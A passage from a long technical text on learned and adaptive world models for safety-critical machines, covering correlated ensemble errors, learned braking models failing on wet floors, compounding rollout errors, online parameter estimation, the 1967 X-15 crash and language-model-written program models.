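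Grouping the programs in threes and taking a majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the original average, and two better programs could easily outvote it. Voting could not remove a mistake that most of a group shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

### Do learned models check one another?

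An ensemble is a set of learned models whose outputs a system combines. Its members may come from different companies, yet they often learn from overlapping data. How much they add depends on the correlation between their errors, written ρ, which is 0 when one model's errors give no information about the other's and 1 when both err on exactly the same cases. If each of two models has an error rate p, then both are wrong with probability

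p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 10⁻⁵ and ρ = 0.01, this again gives about 10⁻⁷. Measured correlations are much higher than 0.01. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used the general form of this equation to study pairs of language models that judged whether statements were true. Under one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, that share rose slightly.

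Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. The more accurate the models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, so greater accuracy does not solve the problem by itself.

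Larger panels add less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so by a standard statistical formula the nine models were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, which is far too low for agreement to count as proof of safety.

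Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that all 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems. Voting cannot produce the correct answer when none of the models gives it. How often this happens cannot be inferred from the average correlation between pairs of models, because sets with the same pairwise correlations can differ in how often every model fails. Anyone who relies on an ensemble therefore has to measure directly how often all its models fail together.

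These experiments used text questions that models often get wrong, and a vehicle's vision system may behave differently. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested object detectors on images from a driving simulator, which is closer to the cart's situation. They scored each object, including false detections. A single detector was right on 80.6% of them. With five detectors of different designs, at least one was right on 95.6%, and with one detector and five camera positions the figure was 90.3%. Detectors with similar designs tended to make the same errors.

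That is a substantial improvement, but the system would reach 95.6% only if it always chose a detector that was right. In the other 4.4% of cases every detector was wrong, so comparing them would give no warning. All five were right in only 62.8%. A cart could brake whenever any detector reports an obstacle, which would catch more real obstacles but also cause more needless stops.

An ensemble is thus a real but weak cross-check. Disagreement is a useful reason to slow down, and agreement is modest evidence that the answer is right. Shared errors are not unique to learned models, since the human-written programs of 1986 also failed together. But engineers can search the written assumptions of hand-built models for one that two channels share, while two networks trained only on pictures of dry floors share an assumption that nobody wrote down. A sensor that measures wheel slip would check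 them better than a third network trained on the same pictures. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest separate sensors and simpler perception for a safety system, but they would not multiply the failure rates. They rely on this diversity only to reduce how often a conventional backup guard, itself a form of dissimilar redundancy, has to act.

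## Models learned from data before deployment

Engineers usually train a world model on recorded data and freeze it before deployment. Two networks can share an assumption about dry floors because of how they were trained. Models that keep changing during use raise further problems.

### From camera images to a plan

Suppose the cart has recorded thousands of drives. Each is a sequence of camera images o₁, o₂, … and braking commands a₁, a₂, …, with no labels for position, speed or friction. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, describe the two main parts of a model trained on such data:

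1. The encoder E compresses an observation into a short list of numbers, the latent state: zₜ = E(oₜ).
2. The predictor P takes the latent state and an action, and returns a prediction of the next latent state: ẑₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ, aₜ).

A single image does not show how fast the cart is moving, so the encoder may also need earlier images and commands. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on learned models, gives a definition in which the predictor can also forecast a safety cost, such as a collision.

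Both parts are usually neural networks, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The training algorithm takes a recorded moment, predicts what comes next and computes a loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the recording. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

Once the model is frozen, a planner can use it. The planner encodes the current image, proposes commands for the next H steps and applies P repeatedly, feeding each predicted state back in. Researchers call the resulting sequence a rollout. The planner looks for the commands that minimise the total cost

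J = Σ c(ẑₖ, aₖ), summed over the H steps,

where c is large for states in which the cart has hit something. A common method samples many command sequences at random, keeps the cheapest and samples again around those. The cart carries out the first few commands and then plans again from a new image.

Alternatively, engineers can use rollouts from the model to train a controller in advance. The controller may never use the model again, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can retain the model's biases.

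### Predicting images or predicting latent states

In the Dreamer line of agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, the model also has a decoder D that turns a latent state back into an image. In simplified form, its prediction loss is

‖D(ẑₜ₊₁) − oₜ₊₁‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the predicted pixels and the recorded ones. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, has no decoder. It encodes the next image as well, and compares the two latent states:

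‖P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖² + λR.

Without the second term, an encoder could achieve a perfect loss by returning zero for every image, but its output would contain no information about the images. Researchers call this collapse. R penalises collapse, and λ sets how heavily. LeWorldModel, a JEPA from 2026, uses an R that pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with the same spread in every direction.

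A model that reconstructs images uses capacity on every visible detail, including scuff marks on the warehouse wall. A JEPA can ignore the scuff marks, but it may also drop the shine of a wet floor if the shine never helped prediction during training. Reconstruction is more likely to preserve the shine, though the predictor may not learn to connect it with braking. Reconstruction also gives people a picture to inspect, but Wang and colleagues warn that a realistic picture can hide wrong physics.

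Both approaches have produced large systems. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several. V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from web and robot video, predicts latent states, and can guide a robot arm in tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 (2026) accepts text, images, video, audio and actions, and generates video, audio and actions. DreamZero and LingBot-VA (both 2026) predict the future and the robot's next actions together. The 2025 version of Dreamer trains agents inside its world model.

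### Dry-floor data and a wet floor

The cart's braking shows how such a model can be both accurate and dangerous. Let g be a shine reading from the camera, 0 on a dry floor and 1 on a wet one, and suppose the model predicts stopping distance as

d = w·v²·(1 + k·g).

The true values are w = 1/16 and k = 1, which give stopping distances of 25 m on a dry floor and 50 m on a wet one at 20 m/s. The training data contain 1,000 stops, all on dry floors, where g is zero. Because k·g is then zero for any k, the data determine w precisely but provide no information about k. Training changes each weight according to its effect on the loss, and k has no effect, so it keeps its starting value. If that value is zero, the model predicts 25 m on a wet floor at 20 m/s instead of 50 m.

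The prediction also looks certain. If the recorded stops scatter around the formula with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, a model that reports its own uncertainty will give about 25 ± 1 m. The true distance is fifty standard deviations from that prediction. Testing the model on another 200 dry stops would not reveal the problem. A planner that relied on this prediction might start braking 26 m from the obstacle, far too late to stop.

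Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, calls a confident prediction outside a model's region of validity a "silent failure" and argues that models that fail this way should not control systems such as power grids. Ghosh would accept a model with a modest range if it can detect when it has left that range, but not a more accurate model that lacks this ability.

The same thing happens in learned physics simulators. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) reports that a model trained with one physical width set to 0.10 had 111 times as much error when tested with the width set to 0.16. A control model of the same type, given the right physics for the new width, had only 1.4 times the usual error. The new setting was therefore learnable, but the first model lacked the necessary information. In another of the paper's tests, a milder change multiplied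 the error by seven.

### Small errors in a long rollout

Even on the floors it was trained on, a learned model is slightly wrong at every step, and a rollout feeds each error into the next prediction. If training gives the cart's model a deceleration of 8.2 m/s² instead of 8, the predicted position is wrong by 1 mm after the first tenth of a second of braking from 20 m/s. The speed error grows with each step, so the position error grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. By the time the cart stops, the predicted position is wrong by 61 cm.

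Some systems also amplify errors that already exist. If each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error ε in the same direction, then after n steps the total is

eₙ = ε·(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

With ε = 1 mm and L = 1.1, the error is about 10 cm after 25 steps, 1.2 m after 50 and 138 m after 100. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 1 cm. An unstable machine, such as a robot balancing on one leg, behaves more like the L = 1.1 case, so a small average error per step is weak evidence that a long rollout will be accurate.

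In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a planet's path around the sun. They gave it 50 recorded positions and had it predict the next 50, feeding each prediction back in as input. Small early errors often grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding moderate random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this because the network learned to continue from slightly wrong inputs, but too much noise obscured the orbit.

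Frequent replanning also limits how far errors build up, since each new image replaces the accumulated prediction. It cannot help a cart that can no longer stop in time. Planning can make errors worse, because a planner that searches for the best-scoring rollout tends to find those in which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

### What learning adds

Despite these problems, engineers have good reasons to want learned models. Ghosh compares them with reduced-order models, an older technique that can describe the air temperature in a data centre as a weighted sum of fixed patterns extracted from measurements. One such model used about a hundred sensors, predicted the effect of changes to the air conditioning, and had error bounds.

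Fixed patterns do not describe a hot spot well as it moves across the room, because each new position may need another pattern. A neural encoder can represent nonlinear structure, such as the spot's position, with far fewer numbers. The older models also needed fresh calibration for each building, whereas a network can apply what it learned from many installations to a new one. The third advantage Ghosh gives is a longer prediction horizon, since the error bounds on the older models held for only seconds. However, the learned models' longer predictions have no such bounds, so the two horizons are not fully comparable.

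Perception may be the most important advantage of learned models for the cart. Nobody can write equations that turn a million pixels into "wet concrete, four metres ahead, partly behind a pallet". Neural networks learn this kind of mapping from examples. Without it, a camera-based machine has no state from which to predict.

These advantages depend on suitable data. Ghosh notes that there is no internet-sized collection of recordings from a single data centre or power line, and that careful operators avoid the most informative events, such as faults.

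### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

A model can also predict well without capturing the structure of its surroundings. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

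They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from shortest routes, another from approximately shortest routes, and a third from random walks. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

The researchers also compared pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination still ahead, so the same onward routes were legal after both. A perfect map would score 1 on this test. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model scored 0.50. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes included streets that could not physically exist.

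The weakness appeared when the researchers forced the models to take detours. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's routes were valid. When they replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, 66% of its routes were valid, and when they replaced 10%, only 6% were. The random-walk model was much more robust, with about half its routes still valid when they replaced 75% of its turns.

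Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later found a highly accurate map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the network's internal numbers at least 90% of the time. They also edited those numbers to represent the taxi at another intersection. For 94% of the intersections tested, the model then chose a correct turn for the new position in more than half of the trials, which is evidence that it uses the map.

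The network's errors came instead from interference between the overlapping patterns it uses to store thousands of intersections. Late in a long route, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for a wrong one can interfere. Training included few such situations. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

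The 2024 assessment of the random-walk model's map was therefore too harsh, but its warning about reliability still holds. The other two models did much worse on the same internal test, with only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections reaching the 90% mark. Even with the right map, a taxi can take a wrong turn if it has the wrong position.

### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the test moved from streets to orbits. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. On new systems its R² was above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.)

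Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had learned something like this law, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict forces, but its predictions were poor. The team used a program that searches for formulas to describe the predicted forces, and got a different wrong law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and not on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

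Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead supplied continuous coordinates and added noise. With 100 past positions as input, their network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. When they limited the input to the last two positions, they could read the gravitational force from the network's internal values with an R² of 0.999.

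The method succeeded on a simplified version of the task, but it needed human knowledge. The researchers chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equations require no more, and they knew to look for force, so they had in effect written part of the model by hand. The network with the longer memory made better long-range predictions, so anyone who selected models by accuracy alone would have rejected the Newtonian one.

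### Changing the scene

In 2026, Maes and colleagues tested how changed conditions affect planning with learned models in Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Under familiar conditions, plans made with LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate test with a baseline of 50.8%, its success rate fell to 6% with a new background colour, 12% with a new agent colour and 20% with a different block size. But another model, PLDM, did just as well with a differently shaped agent.

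*stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026) reports that a model called DINO-WM succeeded on 94% of tasks taken from expert demonstrations, but only 12% of those whose goals came from an agent moving at random.

Maes and colleagues found that the models' prediction errors largely overlapped between successful and failed plans, so prediction error gave little warning of failure. Similarly, *CausalNav* (2026) reports that models that recovered more of the true causal structure did not give better control on CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task. That result comes from ten training runs, which are too few to rule out a modest link.

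Newer designs withstand some of these changes. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) reports success under image noise and patches that make LeWorldModel fail, and *CF-JEPA* (2026) describes training that does not collapse when irrelevant moving objects appear in the images. Both results concern disturbances that the researchers had anticipated.

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to the wet-floor case. It gives a video generator a real image from a car or robot and two descriptions that differ in one physical detail, such as hard braking on dry asphalt or on ice. The two videos should differ as physics predicts. Across 319 such pairs, the best of nine models scored 51.7%, and the open-source models averaged 28%. The videos ended with the right difference in only 14.2% of the pairs about surface friction, compared with 40.4% of the pairs about how hard the vehicle or robot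 acts. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models respond to what is visible in the first image, which often doesn't show friction.

Another AI model judged the videos and agreed with human raters on 82% of decisions, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The generators were general-purpose systems controlled by text, so a model trained on a vehicle's own commands might do better. Still, many of the videos looked right individually, and only comparing them showed that the generator had ignored the road surface.

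### When training must recover the true state

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that under certain conditions a joint-embedding model must recover the variables underlying its images. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar latent states to related observations, such as neighbouring video frames, while keeping their distribution Gaussian.

Let s be the list of N true variables, and s′ their values a moment later. The theorem assumes that:

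- the variables are independent of one another and follow a Gaussian distribution that stays the same over time;
- they change according to s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²)·η, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and η is fresh Gaussian noise;
- the latent state z has exactly N numbers, and training reaches the best possible result.

The encoder minimises the average of ‖z′ − z‖² while keeping the latent state z Gaussian with unit spread. The lowest possible value is 2(1 − ρ)N, which the encoder reaches only if z = Qs, where s is the true state and Q is a rotation or reflection. The latent state then preserves all distances between true states, although a single coordinate of z may mix several state variables.

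The proof splits any encoder into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one moment to the next, these parts have correlations of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, or 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 when ρ = 0.9. Any nonlinear part therefore makes neighbouring latent states less alike and raises the loss, so the best encoder is linear. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, only Gaussian ones give this guarantee. If training falls slightly short of the optimum, the recovered state is only slightly wrong. They checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard results as given.

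The cart does not meet these assumptions. Its floor is either wet or dry, so the floor's condition does not follow a bell curve, and the cart's speed falls steadily while it brakes. The theorem also covers only the state. A model must still learn how actions change that state, and the dry-floor model got this wrong. A further theorem shows that planning in the latent state works as well as planning in the true state, but only for cost functions that a rotation leaves unchanged. The rule "never pass the obstacle" depends on a particular direction, so this theorem does not cover it, and someone has to find that direction in z.

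*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) cautions that if the latent state has many more numbers than the world has variables, the Gaussian condition alone does not determine which numbers carry the information. *DSReg* (2026) aims for a stronger result, in which each latent number matches one true variable, though the order and signs may differ. That would make it easier for an inspector to look for friction.

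Klindt and colleagues showed how much the training data matter using a simulated two-jointed arm. An encoder trained on images with Gaussian joint angles recovered the angles with an R² of 0.95, but the overall R² never exceeded 0.5 when they used recordings of the same arm under a trained controller. A competent controller repeats a narrow range of movements, so they recommend data from something closer to random exploration. The Manhattan results are consistent with this, as the model trained on random walks had by far the best map. Warehouse operators can close an aisle, wet the floor and let the cart brake at random, but reactor operators cannot explore this way because the data they most need come from conditions they work to prevent.

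## Models built or revised while the system runs

A cart with training data only from dry floors will sooner or later brake on a wet one. If its model is frozen, the first wet stop teaches it nothing. If the model can change during operation, the cart can brake earlier next time. Such changes come in three degrees:

- The system adjusts numbers in a fixed model. The cart keeps the formula v²/(2b) and re-estimates b.
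- The system changes the model's structure, for example by adding a term for the shine of the floor.
- The system writes a new model, such as a program that simulates the warehouse.

Software engineers use "models at run time" in a slightly different sense. Fraunhofer's *Understanding Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) takes its definition from a 2009 article, which describes such a model as "a causally connected self-representation of the associated system". The connection works in both directions. If the cart's camera fails, its software marks the camera as failed in a stored list of parts and settings. If the software then lowers the top speed in that list, the cart slows down. People usually design the structure of a self-model like this list, whereas some robots work out a model of their own bodies by moving.

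### Estimating the brakes from each reading

A common method for the first degree is recursive least squares. Least squares picks the value of b that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and measured decelerations. The recursive version updates that value after each measurement without storing earlier measurements. Each time a new measurement arrives, the method multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a forgetting factor λ, above 0 and at most 1, so a λ below 1 gives older measurements less weight.

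Let u be the braking command, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and y the measured deceleration, so that y equals ub plus noise. The software stores an estimate b̂ and a number P that represents its uncertainty. Each measurement triggers three steps:

1. Compute the gain, K = Pu / (λ + u²P).
2. Correct the estimate: b̂ becomes b̂ + K(y − ub̂).
3. Update the uncertainty: P becomes (P − KuP)/λ.

After many measurements at full braking, K settles at 1 − λ. With λ = 0.8, each new measurement moves the estimate a fifth of the way to the reading. Suppose the estimate has settled at 8 m/s² and the cart then rolls onto a wet floor, where every reading is 4 m/s².

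| Readings on the wet floor | Estimate of b (m/s²) | Predicted stopping distance from 20 m/s | Impact speed if the cart brakes at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 25.0 m | 14.1 m/s |
| 1 | 7.20 | 27.8 m | 13.3 m/s |
| 2 | 6.56 | 30.5 m | 12.5 m/s |
| 3 | 6.05 | 33.1 m | 11.6 m/s |
| 5 | 5.31 | 37.7 m | 9.9 m/s |
| 10 | 4.43 | 45.2 m | 6.2 m/s |

After ten readings the estimate is only 11% too high, but the cart would still hit the obstacle at 22 km/h. Whenever the floor gets more slippery, the estimate lags behind the change and is too high, which is dangerous. When the floor dries, the lag only makes the cart stop early.

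A smaller λ shortens the lag but lets more noise through. With λ = 0.8, the random error in the estimate is about a third of the error in a single reading. With λ = 0.99, it is 7% of the single-reading error, but closing half the gap takes 69 readings. With λ = 1, the method weights all readings equally, so after 1,000 dry readings the first wet one lowers the estimate by 0.004 m/s².

As P shrinks towards zero, the estimator becomes too slow to follow a sudden change, such as a drone picking up a load. Ujjawal, Nair and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Learn Structure, Adapt on the Fly*, using a drone with a robotic arm. Their software resets P to a larger value whenever the running average of its errors passes a threshold. They acknowledge that the method loses its strict guarantee of optimality as a result.

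The opposite problem arises when the cart isn't braking. Then u is zero and the readings contain no information about b, but step 3 still divides P by λ each time. After 20 such steps with λ = 0.8, P has grown from 0.2 to about 17, and the next reading at full braking gets a gain of 0.96. If a faulty sensor gives that reading as 12 m/s², the estimate jumps from 8 to 11.8 and the predicted stopping distance falls to 17 m. Engineers can prevent this by pausing the update while the brakes are off, or by capping P.

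### The X-15 crash of 1967

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. Its control surfaces were powerful in dense air and had almost no effect at the edge of space, so no single control setting suited the whole flight. One of the three aircraft carried the MH-96, an adaptive flight control system that adjusted its own settings.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the system worked. When the pilot moved the stick, a simple fixed model gave the rate at which the aircraft should pitch or roll. The system compared this with the actual rate and moved the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. It raised the constant of proportionality, or gain, until the controls began to oscillate slightly, a sign that they were close to instability, and lowered it if the oscillation grew too large.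 The gain was therefore an indirect estimate of how effective the control surfaces were, and was higher when they were less effective.

Over 65 flights, the system kept the aircraft's response to the stick nearly the same across almost all aerodynamic flight conditions. It also damped unwanted motion earlier during re-entry than the fixed-gain systems in the other two aircraft. The designers hadn't needed accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics.

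However, the gain was often wrong. Electrical noise and abrupt pilot commands could push it too low. During re-entry, slack in the mechanical controls could keep it at its maximum after the denser air required a lower value. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and on two flights pitch control used all of their movement, so the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

On 15 November 1967 the X-15 broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in the wing tip began to arc, and the electrical disturbance lasted nearly three minutes.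 Managers did not consider the equipment critical to the flight, so nobody had required environmental tests of it. Adams reported warning lights, and ground controllers acknowledged them but continued the mission.

The aircraft drifted sideways. Adams probably misread his main attitude display, which had two modes. Just under four minutes after launch, he reported a spin. After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

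Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. Adams was supposed to switch off the adaptive system when he took manual control, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillations. Barshi and colleagues also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. The 1971 report gives a slightly different account of the break-up, in which the overloaded system could no longer damp the motion left over from the spin, and that motion continued until it exceeded the aircraft's structural limits.

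Both accounts attribute the break-up, but not the spin, to the adaptive system. NASA's engineers traced the losses of control to large signals that masked the small oscillation the system used to set its gain, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. The crash is therefore good evidence that an adaptation rule can fail when its input no longer indicates what the designers assumed, though it is weak evidence against adaptation in general. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the agency borrowed concepts from the X-15 for the adaptive control of its Space Launch System rocket.

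### Drones that learn in flight

Modern systems can adjust thousands of numbers in flight. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, combined a hand-built model with a learned correction. In simplified form, their drone's model is

acceleration = thrust − gravity + r(x, a),

where r is a neural network that takes the drone's state x and command a and predicts the acceleration that the simple physics leaves out. A second output corrects the drone's rotation.

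A ground computer refits r to recent flight data, then retrains the controller inside the updated model. It also speeds up the planned path, applying a penalty that rises steeply when the predicted tracking error passes a set threshold. Over about 100 seconds of flight, the drone's top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s.

Each update took about nine seconds. When the researchers clipped the propellers of the 192 g drone or added a 60 g load, it strayed well off its path until the first update, and then the error dropped sharply. A drone flying a cautious practice path can survive nine seconds with a wrong model, but the cart, at 20 m/s, travels 180 m in that time.

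Adjusting fewer numbers reduces the computation needed for each update. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) describes a drone that adapted only 100 numbers, about 1% of its network's weights. When carrying an extra 350 g, which raised its mass by 35%, the drone returned to its target height of 1 m within about seven seconds. Without adaptation, it stayed too low.

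Ujjawal and colleagues kept their whole network frozen and used recursive least squares to fit a linear correction on top. They trained the network with loads of up to 400 g and tested it with 500 g. On the faster of two pick-and-place runs, the tracking error was 2.22 for a conventional adaptive controller, 0.47 for the frozen network alone, and 0.39 for the network with its correction. Most of the improvement came from training before the flight. Ujjawal and colleagues argue that the system is stable by citing known results about its separate parts, but they did not prove that the combination is stable.

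### Switching between structures

Re-estimating b doesn't help enough if the formula is too simple. On a floor with scattered puddles, the estimate would swing between 4 and 8 m/s² and always lag a few readings behind the true value. The cart would do better with a second formula for wet patches and a rule for switching to it.

In the Fraunhofer article, Mario Trapp recommends separating the software that does the work from the software that adapts it. The adapting software continuously monitors the system and its surroundings, analyses whether a change would help, plans the change and carries it out. Where safety is at stake, Trapp advises engineers to limit the adapting software to modes they have defined beforehand. For example, a route planner might have several algorithms, each with its own settings for maximum speed and minimum distance. The engineers specify which combinations are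 allowed, and the adapting software picks the most useful one for the situation.

If the set of mode combinations is defined, engineers can establish in advance that the system will never enter an inconsistent one, but the set can become very large. Six components with three modes each give 729 combinations, which a computer can check one by one, but twenty such components give about 3.5 billion. Trapp therefore suggests keeping only the modes that make the most difference.

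This kind of adaptation cannot produce a mode that nobody thought of. If someone spills oil and the cart has modes only for wet and dry floors, both modes are wrong. For such cases, Trapp's design includes a slower outer loop in which the system reports what it could not handle and engineers add modes.

### World models written as programs

In the third degree, a language model writes the world model as a computer program. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an agent that writes a Python program to explain what happens when it acts. Systems of this kind work roughly as follows:

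1. The agent acts and records each state, action and next state.
2. A language model reads some of the records and writes a program that should reproduce them.
3. Ordinary software runs the program on the records and finds the wrong predictions.
4. The language model repairs the program, and step 3 runs again.
5. A planner uses the program to choose actions, which produce new records.

For a cart that has braked only on dry floors, the program might contain this function, which gives the speed a tenth of a second later:

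```
def next_speed(v, braking):
    return max(0, v - 0.8) if braking else v
```

The function reproduces every dry stop in the records. On a wet floor it would be as wrong as the learned model trained on the same data, but an inspector can see at once that it has no input for the floor's condition. On the first wet stop, it predicts a drop from 20 to 19.2 m/s, but the cart's measured speed is 19.6 m/s. The language model might then add that input. It might also add a special case for a starting speed of exactly 20 m/s, which would fit the new record but be useless at any other speed.

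WorldCoder also favours programs in which the agent can obtain a reward, as long as they fit the records. This optimism encourages exploration in a game, but it would be dangerous in a cart, because an untested floor would count as safe until the cart failed to stop properly.

Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder in simple grid worlds, where it needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning. It also takes little compute to use because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, planning with the finished program requires no further calls to the language model.

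One long program becomes difficult to write and repair as the environment gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, therefore used hundreds of short programs, each covering one regularity, such as "touching a skull kills the player". The system treats each program's output as a probability distribution pᵢ and multiplies the distributions together:

p(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

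The weight θᵢ sets how much program i counts. An algorithm fits the weights to the records and removes programs whose weight is too low.

Suppose one program gives a 90% chance that braking lowers the cart's speed by 0.8 m/s per step and a 10% chance that it lowers it by 0.4. A second program reverses those odds on shiny floors only. With weights of 1 and 2 used as exponents, the scores on a shiny floor are 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 for the larger drop and 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 for the smaller one. Scaling the scores to add up to one gives the smaller drop a probability of 90%. On a dull floor, the second program treats both drops as equally likely, so the combined probabilities are the same as the first program's.

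Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. It began with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, less than a minute of play, and then trained for at most 3,000 steps. They compared it with WorldCoder and with PPO, a standard model-free reinforcement learning method. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and a positive score in Montezuma's Revenge means the agent reached a key.

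| Method | Experience | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | Demonstration and up to 3,000 steps | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | Demonstration and up to 3,000 steps | −12.3 | 100 |
| PPO | 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned far more from little data than the other methods, and it reached the key in a rearranged version of Montezuma's Revenge without a new demonstration. But it lost at Pong, where PPO won easily after enough practice. Its programs got the positions of the player and other objects from a separate object detector, not directly from the screen image, and the researchers had to adjust the detector by hand for each game. The comparable step for the cart is recognising a wet floor.

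A written description can sometimes replace much of the experience needed to build a model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such models, describes a 2025 system by Lehrach and colleagues that turns a game's rules, written in ordinary language, into a Python simulator. A search algorithm then uses the simulator to plan moves. This approach suits games better than warehouse carts, because warehouses don't have a complete set of written rules.

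Newer systems focus on preventing bad repairs. *PatchWorld* (2026) accepts a repair only if it improves the program's score on a full set of validation records. This rule would reject a change that corrects the prediction for one wet stop but worsens the predictions for many dry ones. It can't detect errors in conditions that the records don't cover.

*VisualPatchWorld* (2026) uses one call to the language model to generate a family of possible programs, then uses ordinary software to fit their constants and select among them. Building a model took three to ten minutes on an ordinary processor. In Push-T, the block-pushing task, planning with the first programs selected succeeded only about 19% to 23% of the time. Those programs contained the wrong law for the pusher, and the fitted constants partly hid the mistake. The same error could occur with the cart if a single b were fitted to a mixture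 of wet and dry stops, giving a value that is wrong for both floors.

The paper also describes a test on Reacher, a simulated arm, in which researchers ran each program for ten steps with constant extreme commands, starting from 40 recorded states. Programs that kept the elbow within its limit scored 98% to 100% on the task, while those that let it pass the limit scored 77% to 86%. Ordinary records may contain few extreme movements, so replaying them could miss the difference.

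These programs are self-built models that people can read, replay and test without the language model that wrote them. Some researchers also use software to formally verify machine-written models. A model made of readable programs can still be hard to understand as a whole. PoE-World's models can exceed 4,000 lines, and a reader who understands one short program still needs to know its weight and the weights of competing programs to work out what the whole model predicts.

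### What certifiers accept

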